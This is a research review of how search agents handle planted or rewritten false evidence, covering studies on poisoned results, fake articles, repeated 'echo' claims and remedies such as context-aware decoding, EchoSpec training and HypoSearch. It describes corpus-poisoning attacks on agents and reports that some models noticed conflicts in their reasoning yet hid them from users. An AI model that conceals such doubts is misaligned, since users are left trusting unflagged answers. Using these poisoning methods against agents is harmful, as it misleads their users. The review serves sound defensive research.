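Changing every name in a corpus makes a model's memories useless, but if the names stay and the facts change, those memories contradict the corpus. An agent that searches this second kind of corpus freely might never retrieve the contradicting evidence, might retrieve it and reject it, or might accept it over its own memory.

Researchers have set a model's memory against its search results in three ways. They can rewrite every relevant result, so that the agent finds no support for the true answer. They can add a false page and leave the true ones in place. Or they can remove pages, as *LiveBrowseComp* did with the supporting documents. If every relevant result is rewritten, the agent can get the right answer only from memory, but if a false page is added, it can also find the answer by reading more.

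### Rewriting every relevant result

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions that its makers keep up to date. The agents wrote their own queries for a commercial search service, could search repeatedly, and received up to five results per search. Before the agents saw the results, GPT-5.6 Luna edited them to state an answer the researchers had chosen. It also removed the true answer from the text and web addresses, but kept the names of the sites. If no result addressed the question, it added the chosen answer to the most relevant one.

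The researchers chose three false answers for each question, one plausible, one unrelated and one fictitious, and used each in a separate run. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated answer was "11", the correct answer to a different question, and the fictitious one was Teslan Fengrave. When a question asked for a number or date, they replaced the fictitious name with an absurd value, such as 54543 for the year 1971.

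The table shows the averages. For the override rate, an answer counted as known if the model got it right without tools in at least two of three attempts.

| Planted answer | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Fictitious or absurd | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Unrelated | 12.6% | 6.6% |

Models rejected unrelated answers most often, probably because many were the wrong kind of thing. If a question about German politics calls for a person, a model can rule out "11" without any knowledge of the subject.

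Many of the plausible answers had once been correct, so a model with outdated knowledge might say "Olaf Scholz" without reading anything. That reply counts as a success for the planted text in the adoption rate but not in the override rate.

Plausible false answers overrode 21.3% of correct ones in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 76.4% in GPT-5.4 nano. How much a model knows does not fully explain the difference. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered almost the same share of questions correctly without tools (67.8% and 67.0%), but their override rates were 66.0% and 30.0%.

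The researchers also tested four stronger models on 90 of the questions, using only plausible false answers. These models are no longer the strongest available.

| Model | Received the planted answer | Adoption rate | Override rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% (23.5 to 50.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% (13.6 to 54.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% (25.6 to 54.3) |
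| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% (23.8 to 46.8) |

The override rates are lower than the average for the 14 models, but the intervals are wide. Sonnet 5 received the planted answer on only 60% of the questions (first column), probably because it answered most of the others without searching. Across all 90 questions, Sonnet 5 gave the planted answer about 36% of the time and Grok 4.6 gave it about 49% of the time, even though Grok had the lowest adoption rate of the four.

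### Does it matter that the agent did the searching?

Yang and colleagues also tested, with six models, whether findings from supplied passages carry over to agents that search for themselves. These agents adopted the plausible false answer 75.4% of the time. The rate was 77.4% when the researchers put similar search results into the prompt as something the user had found online, and 82.7% when they put them under the heading "Context".

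Searching therefore made models at most slightly more resistant. Much of the difference came from one model, Gemma 4 31B, whose rate rose from 66.0% to 85.6%. For short factual questions with thoroughly rewritten results, tests with supplied passages seem to be a fair guide to how an agent behaves when it searches.

This doesn't hold for every tool. In another part of the study, the agents ran code to do arithmetic and the researchers altered the output. The six models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but 1.8% of the time when a user stated it.

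### Facts that can change and facts that can't

An agent can't easily tell whether the web has been edited or the world has changed. If every result names a new chancellor, believing them may be sensible. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the old chancellor. By Bayes' rule, five independent pages naming the new one would outweigh that prior if each was four times as likely to do so when the change is real as when it isn't.

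This defence is weaker for facts that can't change. Without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the rewritten results. FreshQA labels each question by how quickly its answer changes, so its labels can be used to check whether the models treated fixed facts differently from changing ones.

| How quickly the answer changes | Adoption rate | Override rate |
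|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

The adoption rate rises with how quickly a fact changes, but the override rate is nearly flat. Models accepted more false answers about fast-changing facts mainly because their internal knowledge contained fewer of the true ones. When it did contain the true answer, they abandoned it, on average, almost as often for permanent facts as for temporary ones. A careful reader would abandon permanent facts less often, so the nearly flat override rate is better evidence of overreliance than the overall adoption rate.

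The two models show opposite patterns, which the average doesn't reflect. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a higher override rate for fast-changing facts (34.4%) than for permanent ones (17.4%), as one would hope. GPT-5.4 nano had a higher rate for permanent facts (86.3%) than for fast-changing ones (66.1%).

These results also differ from the DynamicQA finding that models resist correction most on changeable facts. The agents here knew the supposed date, April 21, 2026, which gave them a reason to expect that some facts had changed. DynamicQA measured shifts in probability after a single passage rather than final answers after a search.

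### Doubts that the user never sees

Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, which suggests they may have detected a problem. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind answers that repeated a plausible falsehood. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of these runs and the correct answer in 28.5%, but none of the 670 final answers included a warning to the user. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in about half of the runs, and only one of 731 included a warning to the user.

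The figure for GPT-5.4 mini was only 14.6%, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit doubts that appear in the full text. The Qwen figures are probably a little too high, because a model labelled the conflicts, and when people checked a sample, about one in six of those it had labelled wasn't there.

Mentioning a conflict and then following the results isn't always a mistake, since an agent may reasonably conclude that the pages are newer than its memory. Saying nothing to the user about the disagreement is harder to defend. Across all 14 models and all three kinds of false answer, 5.3% of the replies that adopted a false answer included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of such cases. The other 13 models together did so in about 1.4%.

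### Instructions, labels and training

The researchers tried several remedies, most of them on six models that initially adopted 75.4% of the plausible false answers. The table shows the results of adding an instruction to the prompt.

| Instruction | Adoption with rewritten results | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 90.9% |
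| Check conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% |

The real effects are probably smaller. The reductions were 5.3, 4.0 and 2.9 points on questions where the planted answer reached the model both with and without the instruction. Checking was unlikely to succeed in this design because every further search returned more rewritten results.

Labelling the results helped about as much. Adoption was 70.3% with a low-reliability label and 74.9% with a high-reliability one. Changing the stated source from Wikipedia to X changed adoption by only about a point (72.4% against 71.1%). This fits Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that a site's reputation hardly affects how far models revise their answers.

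Further training did not reliably help. The best method lowered the adoption rate by less than 5 points in Qwen3-30B and by even less in two other models. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful searches instead raised its adoption rate by 12 points.

### One false page in an invented world

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, made a much smaller change than a full rewrite. They had GPT-5 write four fictional worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some of them unreliable. Then they removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without tools in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. In one condition, they added a false article, written for the subject of the question, at the top of the first search's results. All the true articles remained available, and the agent could take up to 100 turns.

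One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, and the false article gave $8.7 million.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

All four models are old and had no memory of these worlds. Mistaken beliefs therefore can't explain the collapse, but the models also had no correct beliefs that might have prevented it. The agents didn't search much more when the false article was present, although the prompt told them to be sceptical and compare sources. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without the article and 6.61 with it.

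Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents treat a high position in the results as a sign of reliability. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they never put the false article lower down or a true article at the top. The false article also had another advantage. According to the paper, no single true article contained the complete answer, while the false one stated an answer outright. (The example about the penalty seems to be an exception.)

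Other details call for some caution. Two more models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored almost zero even without the false article, which is odd because o3 got nearly half the questions right. The researchers also report that people scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, on a sample of 50 questions. A score of 93% isn't possible with one answer per question, so the paper doesn't fully explain how they counted answers. Even so, people outscored the agents by enough to suggest that the questions were answerable.

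### When the truth takes more work to find

*DRNoise* (2026) deliberately makes the correct answer take more work to find than a wrong one. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificates, delivery logs and other records. Two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components. The researchers then add one short review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

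| Model | Correct without the review | Correct with it | Gave the false answer to questions solved before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column counts only questions that the agent had solved without the false document, so the errors don't come from a lack of ability. (Qwen3-32B had solved few, so its figure is less certain.)

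An agent can fail here in two ways. It may stop before it finds records that rule out the false answer, or it may find them and give the false answer anyway. Let $r$ be the chance that it finds such records before stopping. The chance $d$ that it gives the false answer is then

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

where $\delta_0$ is the chance that it does so without those records and $\delta_1$ the chance that it does so with them. Suppose refuting the false answer takes four more searches, and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. It will complete all four only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If it gives the false answer whenever it stops early, it will be wrong 59% of the time, even if it never ignores a refutation.

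GPT-5.4 failed in both ways. With the false document in the corpus, it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete set of records in 16 of 100 tasks instead of 45. But in the baseline run, it switched from the right answer to the false one in 68 tasks, including 10 where it had retrieved a complete set. So having a complete set didn't prevent the error in at least 10 of the 16 tasks. The text it saw may have lacked some of the decisive details, because the search tool showed at most 512 tokens of each document.

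When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the original records directly, along with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. It also did much better, with 63 correct, when they replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer. Much of the model's vulnerability to the false document therefore comes from the difficulty of piecing together the true answer from the records.

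Verification helped more here than in the study with rewritten results, presumably because there was something true to find. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64 and 67, but the researchers wrote those instructions knowing that the false document was a summary.

How often GPT-5.4 adopted the false claim depended partly on the claim's source. It did so in 84.0% of previously solved tasks when the claim appeared in a trade publication, 82.7% when it appeared in an official audit, and 54.3% when it appeared in a hesitant, anonymous forum post. A person without time to check the records might reasonably trust an audit, but not such a post.

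### Timing in long research reports

The experiments so far asked for short answers. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a false conclusion and documents to support it. They tested two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

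Without any false documents, no report did so, which is unsurprising because the conclusions were invented for the tasks. With one false document, 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, and the highest average was 61.0%, with three.

The position of the false documents in the search results hardly affected the rate, which was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. This seems to conflict with Shah and Ozgur's explanation and the strong effects of order in *Cognitive Bias Signatures*. But in that study an agent could open only two documents after one search, whereas an agent that writes a long report can take in many results, so position may matter mainly when it determines which pages the agent reads.

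Timing mattered much more. The rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived partway through, and 85.5% just before the agent wrote its report. Further research apparently gives an agent some chance to displace a false claim. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of this field, also notes that follow-up searches and cross-checking often weaken the effect of a single false page.

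The same models could recognise the false documents when asked to. The researchers had kept only documents that five models, including the three in the experiment, had each classified as misleading after searching for evidence. An agent doing a research task apparently doesn't apply the same check to everything it reads.

Explicit checks reduced the problem but did not solve it. In DeerFlow, with three false documents available, the rate was 60–76% depending on the model. It fell to 37–57% when the prompt included an instruction to verify, and to 20–58% when a second agent checked the finished report. With both methods, it was 15–62%. For one model, the combination did worse than either method alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same corpus and could find the false documents again.

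Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. It received the documents through its local file interface while still searching the web, so it may have treated them as material the user had chosen. But it adopted the conclusion only 8% of the time when the documents came from an institution with little authority.

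### When the false pages disagree with one another

In a full rewrite, every result supports the same false answer. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) instead replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one new document for each query. In the harshest condition, every document was on the right subject but contained severe factual errors, which could differ between documents.

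Twelve agent systems, all built on small or older models, attempted 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, which asks about facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of the questions correctly, and every system answered at least 10% correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy fell almost to zero.

The systems could also answer many HotpotQA questions without a search tool, but hardly any from BrowseComp-Plus, so the correct answers probably came from memory. Rousseau and colleagues say that BrowseComp-Plus questions are too recent for current models to know, but the stronger models in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests answered many of them without tools.

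Systems handled irrelevant documents better than relevant but false ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent for searching scientific papers, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when the documents were irrelevant but only 15.2% when they were relevant and false. Many systems also ignored obvious warning signs. Search-R1, another small agent, stayed between 78% and 80% correct whether the documents seemed to come from reputable sites or from known fake ones. Its accuracy held up because the documents were still factually correct, but it apparently ignored their source.

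### Comparison with the index swaps of 2020 and 2022

The table shows why these percentages can't establish that a 2026 agent is easier to control than the model in the index swaps described at the start. The agent adopts 68% of planted answers, while the earlier model, built by Izacard and colleagues, gave the new answer to 53.1% of the questions after the swap from 2017 to 2020.

| Study | What changed | Could the system still find the original answer? | What the percentage covers |
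|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues; Izacard and colleagues | The whole index | Sometimes, as a past fact | All questions |
| Yang and colleagues | Every relevant result | No | Runs in which the planted answer reached the model |
| Rousseau and colleagues | Every document | No | All questions |
| Shah and Ozgur | One article added | Yes | All questions |
| *DRNoise* | One document added | Yes, by combining records | Questions solved before the change |
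| Zhu and colleagues | One to five documents added | Yes | All completed reports |

The index-swap results cover every question, including those for which the system failed to retrieve the new fact. Izacard and colleagues' figure would have been higher if they had counted only the cases in which the new answer reached the model. The newer figures fall when calculated over all questions. Claude Sonnet 5's adoption rate, for example, falls from 59.3% to 36%.

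The swaps also used real facts from a later or earlier date as the new answers, while recent researchers chose false ones. In one study, the choice of false answer alone moved the average adoption rate from 12.6% to 68.0%. The older models also had much less knowledge for the documents to contradict. A comparable model knew few of the answers without documents, while the 14 agents answered an average of 54.7% of the FreshQA questions correctly without tools.

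A 2020 Wikipedia is largely consistent with itself. If a footballer has moved to Everton, the pages on the player, his old club and his new club should agree. Real updates are often less complete. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, HoH, in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the system also retrieved current ones. Someone who corrects one page and leaves ten old copies in the index may therefore get a different result from either a full swap or a full rewrite.

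### Why agents keep wrong guesses and accept false pages

Agents in earlier experiments kept wrong guesses despite contrary evidence, but the agents here gave up correct answers after reading false pages. These results are compatible because the conditions that lead agents to keep a guess were mostly absent here.

The first condition is what the query retrieves. GPT-5.6 Luna included a user's wrong suggestion in most of its queries, so it seldom retrieved the documents that would have corrected that suggestion. In the study with rewritten results, the wording of a query couldn't have this effect, because the results gave the planted answer whatever the agent typed.

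Plausible, direct statements also have an advantage over evidence that takes work to interpret. Even when the correct page was at the top of the results, the agents tested by Pagadala and colleagues opened a decisive source in under half of their runs. They saw only the title and first 500 characters of each page, and the questions combined many obscure clues, so the page may not have looked like an answer. The false pages in *Synthetic Web* and *DRNoise* stated an answer outright. In both cases, the agents tended to miss or neglect the true evidence, which was harder to recognise.

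The strength of the belief should also matter. A guess at an obscure BrowseComp question may be little more than a hunch, and agents often dropped such guesses when they found no support. In the experiment with generated documents, models kept facts from Wikipedia more often. But the Laika example shows that a model can abandon even a well-known fact. None of these studies measured how an agent's confidence before the search affected whether it accepted a false page.

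### The experiment that is still missing

The next step is to let an agent search freely through a whole, consistent corpus of changed facts, and to vary how firmly it believes the original facts. A search of recent papers found no experiment that does all of this.

*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) comes close to providing a corpus that contradicts the model. It starts with 1,000 examples, each with an original and an altered version. One condition uses the altered version of 356 examples and the original version of the rest. The 356 were chosen to avoid direct contradictions, so no two give different values for the same property of the same thing. The agent Search-R1 then retrieves passages from the combined collection. However, almost two thirds of the examples remain true, and the design varies the number of changed facts rather than the strength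 of the model's beliefs.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) comes closer on beliefs. It records what a model believes, then selects search tasks on which the model is confident but wrong. For comparison, it includes tasks on which the model is confidently right or has no strong belief. However, it doesn't change the corpus, so the conflicts come from true evidence and ordinary errors during the search.

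A full experiment could combine these ideas with the paired corpora of Gu and colleagues:

1. Researchers ask each model every question many times without tools, and group the questions by how consistently and confidently it gives the right answer.
2. They change the facts but keep the real names, and carry each change through the corpus. If Peru has a different president, the pages on its elections and its cabinet must agree.
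3. The agent searches the original corpus, the fully changed one, one with half of the relevant pages changed, and one with a single changed page. A further version removes the relevant pages, and another uses invented names to show how the agent behaves without any memory.
4. The researchers record whether the agent searched, whether its queries contained the remembered answer, which pages it received and opened, and whether it answered, abstained or reported a conflict.

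If a belief mainly affects the search, the model will retrieve the changed pages less often as the belief grows stronger, but its adoption rate for the pages it retrieves will stay about the same. If the belief mainly affects how the model reads the pages, the model will retrieve them just as often, but its adoption rate will fall. A better index or broader queries might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

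An experiment would need a separate control for the number of changed facts. An agent that notices several errors about things it knows well could reasonably conclude that the whole corpus is unreliable, and then reject a claim it would have accepted if that were the only changed fact.

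## Methods that shift the balance between memory and evidence

Developers can train a model to follow its documents more closely, so that its answers reflect corrections to the corpus more often. The model will then also follow false documents more closely. Training a model to resist its documents makes it reject more false pages, but also more corrections.

A small formula shows when each kind of training helps. Suppose a document contradicts the model's memory and exactly one of them is right. Let $c$ be the share of such conflicts in which the document is right. The model follows a correct document at rate $f_1$ and a wrong one at rate $f_0$. Its accuracy is

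$$A = c\,f_1 + (1-c)(1-f_0)$$

Suppose training raises the rate at which a model follows documents from 50% to 90%, whether the documents are correct or wrong. If the documents are correct in 80% of conflicts, accuracy rises from 50% to 74%. If they are correct in only 20%, it falls from 50% to 26%. To improve in both cases, the model has to follow correct documents more often than wrong ones, which requires judging how reliable the evidence is. The *ClashEval* results for GPT-4o and Claude Opus showed that models differ in this ability.

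### Amplifying the document's effect on the answer

Context-aware decoding (CAD), a method from 2023, changes how a model picks each word of its answer. The program runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, use a formula that becomes CAD when $\alpha$ is constant:

$$z_t^{\text{final}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_t^{\text{doc}} - \alpha\,z_t^{\text{no doc}}$$

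Here $z_t$ is the set of scores the model gives to possible next words at step $t$, before it converts them into probabilities. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, each word's new score is $p_{\text{doc}} \times (p_{\text{doc}}/p_{\text{no doc}})^{\alpha}$, and the program then rescales these scores to sum to 1.

Suppose a document states that the capital of Poland is London, and the model is choosing between two words with $\alpha = 1$.

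| Next word | Without document | With document | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 90% | 60% | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |
| London | 10% | 40% | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |

The document had already multiplied the odds of "London" by six, from 1:9 to 4:6. CAD multiplies them by six again, to 4:1. By Bayes' rule, a reader should end up at these odds after seeing two independent documents of the same strength, so CAD in effect counts one document twice. This can help when a model gives documents too little weight, but CAD would shift the odds toward the document by the same factor if the document were true and the memory false.

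CAD uses the same $\alpha$ for every word, even words such as "the" that the model would predict with or without the document. FIDES sets $\alpha$ separately for each word by combining three measurements: how much the document changes the predicted next word, how much it changes the model's internal state, and how far the prediction shifts between the middle and final layers. In one test, the average $\alpha$ was 0.84 for words in the answer and 0.25 for function words.

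Yu and colleagues tested the methods on passages where they had replaced the answer with a false one. On altered Natural Questions passages, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's false answer 70.2% of the time with ordinary decoding, 81.6% with CAD and 88.2% with FIDES. AdaCAD, which sets one weight for the whole response, reached 84.2%.

The paper also reports that CAD lowered exact-match accuracy over all samples from 34.5% to 30.3%, while FIDES raised it to 43.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the described design, in which each question appears once with the passage and once without. If CAD was right on 81.6% of the half with the passage, its overall score should be at least 40.8%.

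Both methods need about twice the computation of ordinary decoding, and FIDES needs 8% to 11% more than CAD. FIDES also needs access to the model's internal layers, which companies with closed models don't usually give their customers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can follow wrong evidence.

Neither method changes the queries. In the formula for agents, both act only on the last factor, $p_\theta(a \mid h_{T+1})$. They would not help an agent like GPT-5.6 Luna, which mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence after a user suggested a wrong name. If every retrieved page supported that name, the methods would strengthen the mistake.

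An agent's input also contains its own earlier queries and reasoning. If the second run receives only the question, the method will amplify the agent's first guess along with the documents. The FIDES experiments used one supplied document per question, so this problem didn't arise.

### Training an agent to look past repeated claims

Many search agents learn to answer questions by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward is usually 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Yang, Zeng and Li (*ECHOSPEC*, November 2026) found that agents trained this way readily follow repeated copies of a false claim.

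The test used 1,114 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The researchers kept the original passage stating the answer in the corpus and added as many as eight "echoes", short paraphrases asserting the same false answer without support. They counted how often an agent switched to the false answer on questions it had previously answered correctly. Qwen2.5-7B switched 41.9% of the time with one echo and 58.8% with eight. Training it with the usual reward lowered the rate with one echo to 35.2% but raised the rate with eight to 67.7%. Seven published agents trained with reinforcement learning switched 58.6% to 72.9% of the time with eight echoes.

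An agent trained on a clean corpus can earn the full reward by stopping at the first passage that states an answer, so it never learns to check further. Search-R1, one of the seven agents, averaged 2.49 searches per question without echoes and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false.

The echoes did harm mainly by keeping the original passage out of the results. With eight echoes, three versions of the 7B model switched in 25% to 34% of cases when they retrieved that passage and in 70% to 85% when they did not. This comparison may overstate how much the passage helps, because agents may find it more often on easier questions.

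The usual reward also gives an agent no incentive to decline questions it can't answer. When the researchers deleted the evidence, the untrained model declined to answer 47% of the time. After 100 steps of training, that rate fell to between 3% and 14%.

EchoSpec changes the whole search policy in two stages. First, a larger model receives hints about which pages lead to the answer and produces example searches, and the agent learns from these examples with the hints removed. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a different reward:

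| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer after retrieving the original passage | 1 |
| Declining when the evidence is missing from the corpus | 1 |
| Correct answer without retrieving the original passage | 0.25 |
| Declining when the corpus contains the answer | 0 |
| Any other outcome, such as a wrong answer | −0.1 |

If the agent has retrieved the passage and has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 0.1(1-p)$ on average. This beats declining when $p$ is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Without the passage, the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. Under the usual reward, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. EchoSpec adds a bonus for retrieving the passage and the pages that lead to it, regardless of the agent's answer.

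During training, the researchers sometimes added text that repeated the true answer in the same wording used to repeat false answers, so that the agent couldn't identify the true answer by style or repetition. They also rewrote some original passages to state a new answer and required the agent to give that answer.

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. TrustRAG is an existing filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups.

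| Version | Switched with one echo | Switched with eight | Retrieved original passage with eight | Declined when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| Usual reward | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| TrustRAG alone | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 48.0% |
| EchoSpec and TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 36.5% |

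The TrustRAG filter alone resisted eight false echoes better than EchoSpec did. But a filter that removes similar passages also removes accurate passages that repeat each other. When the eight echoes were true, TrustRAG cut the untrained model's accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1% on one of the two test sets.

EchoSpec is still far from reliable. With eight false echoes it answered only 16.7% of the questions correctly, and it declined 27.8% of the time even when the evidence was intact. It switched to the false answer 19.0% of the time when the same model wrote the training and test echoes, but 38.8% of the time when different models wrote them. On seven ordinary benchmarks, it answered fewer questions correctly than Search-R1 (34.9% against 38.4%), although it was right more often when it did answer (47.1% against 38.4%).

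The results for rewritten passages suggest that the original dilemma remains. On the first test set, Search-R1 answered 24.1% of questions correctly with the original passages and gave the new answer to 15.0% with the rewritten ones. EchoSpec scored slightly higher with the original passages, at 25.9%, but gave the new answer to only 13.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent declining to answer when a rewritten passage contradicts what it remembers.

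EchoSpec learns to trust a passage with supporting detail more than a bare claim. However, its training treats the original passage as correct even after someone has rewritten it, so an attacker who can edit that page or imitate its style may still mislead the agent.

### Searching during pretraining

In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) introduced search earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. They used one model to insert search queries into ordinary documents, for example just before a date of birth, and added the retrieved text after each query. They then trained another model, QueryLM, to predict the documents and the queries but not the retrieved text. QueryLM could therefore use a search result to predict a date that an ordinary model would have to memorise.

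This changes both how the model writes queries and how it reads the results. The researchers compared QueryLM with models of the same size trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. They then trained both kinds on conversations that included searches. At 400 million parameters, QueryLM averaged 26.2% on eight question sets and the ordinary model averaged 22.4%. At 3.3 billion, the scores were 39.4% and 36.9%.

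To test whether QueryLM follows evidence more closely, Ponkshe and colleagues took 1,000 facts and edited the supporting text to state a false value, such as 1889 for Albert Einstein's year of birth instead of 1879. They measured the model's preference as

$$\log P(\text{true value}) - \log P(\text{false value})$$

A positive number favours the true value. The table shows the averages for the 1.4-billion-parameter models after the search training.

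| Model | No evidence | True evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.82 |
| QueryLM | 0.21 | 0.82 | −1.47 |

True and false evidence both shifted QueryLM's preference more than the ordinary model's, so QueryLM is easier both to correct and to mislead. After false evidence, its preference corresponds to typical odds of about 4.3 to 1 for the false value, compared with 2.3 to 1 for the ordinary model.

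Pretraining with searches may mainly help a model benefit from later search training, rather than cause the effect on its own. Before the search training, the two models reacted about equally to false evidence (−0.91 for QueryLM and −0.99 for the ordinary model) when the ordinary model received the evidence at the start of its input.

The tradeoff is weaker memory. QueryLM did worse without documents, and queries and search results made up over a third of the text its largest version processed in pretraining. The method also requires annotating the whole training corpus, although developers can reuse the annotations for several models. On FreshQA, which includes questions about recent facts, the two kinds of model did about equally well once both had learned to search.

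### Replaying a decision with a different choice

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which of an agent's searches helped. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* by returning to a saved point in the search and running both the action the agent chose and an alternative. The same agent then finishes both versions, and the difference between the final scores estimates how much the decision helped. A run scores 1 only if the agent gives the right answer and identifies the complete set of supporting passages.

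Replaying every decision would be expensive, so a separate predictor estimates the value of each decision and the program replays a random selection. If $d$ is the predicted value, $D$ the difference found by replaying and $q$ the probability of a replay, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D-d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the replay took place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predictor gives 0.2, a replay would show a difference of 1, and the program replays one decision in four. The estimate is 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 when it replays and 0.2 when it doesn't, which averages to the correct value of 1. As with the correction for one-sided reading in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, the estimates are right on average but can be wild individually.

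The method trains every decision from the first search to the final answer. With it, 56.7% of HotpotQA questions got both a correct answer and complete evidence, compared with 52.5% for a method that had the same access to replays but used them differently. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset, the figures were 36.8% and 33.0%.

Meng and colleagues then edited the evidence to test whether the agent changed its answers when it should. Some edits deleted a necessary fact, and others changed a relation, a value or the scope of a statement. The agent correctly changed or withheld its answer in 69.36% of these cases, and the comparison method did so in 63.78%. When an edit only paraphrased the evidence, the agent kept the right answer 92.2% of the time, so it wasn't simply changing its answers more readily.

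The method did worst on edits involving scope, where it scored 62.3%, marginally below another method, C3, at 62.8%. In one example, the model read that not all six sensors had passed a test and concluded that some had, although the sentence would also be true if none had passed.

With the same number of generated tokens, training took about 14% more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. The advantage also depended on the computation budget, and at the largest budget compared on MuSiQue, C3 and a simpler version that chose replays uniformly both did better. Replays also require restoring the search tool exactly as it was, which is difficult on the live web. In these experiments, the agent searched only a small set of passages supplied with each question.

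### Changing the procedure around the model

In earlier experiments, instructions to look for contrary evidence helped some agents but harmed another. Verification prompts and reliability labels had modest effects when every search result was false. The next three methods enforce similar checks in software, without retraining the model.

*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how an agent chooses its first direction. It reports that about 78% of failures on BrowseComp began during early exploration. Agents did best when they investigated specific candidates and switched between them. Those that named candidates but seldom switched succeeded only 25% of the time.

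HypoSearch has the model propose up to five hypotheses when several directions look plausible. The model runs a separate search from each hypothesis and may revise that hypothesis as evidence comes in. It then compares the evidence from all the searches and either answers or proposes new hypotheses. Keeping the searches separate prevents the first guess from filling the input to the others.

On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% with one search to 60.0%. Choosing the most confident of five ordinary runs gave 58.3%, so much of the gain came from trying more than once. All the scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests the test had 60 questions. If so, HypoSearch beat the best alternative by one question with each of the three models tested. Its lead was clearer on FutureX, a set of forecasting questions, where Qwen3.5-122B scored 39.8%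 with HypoSearch and 35.4% with the most confident of five runs.

HypoSearch used about 133 tool calls per question with Kimi-K2.5. That is fewer than the 205 or so used by five ordinary runs of the agent, but still roughly three times as many as one run.

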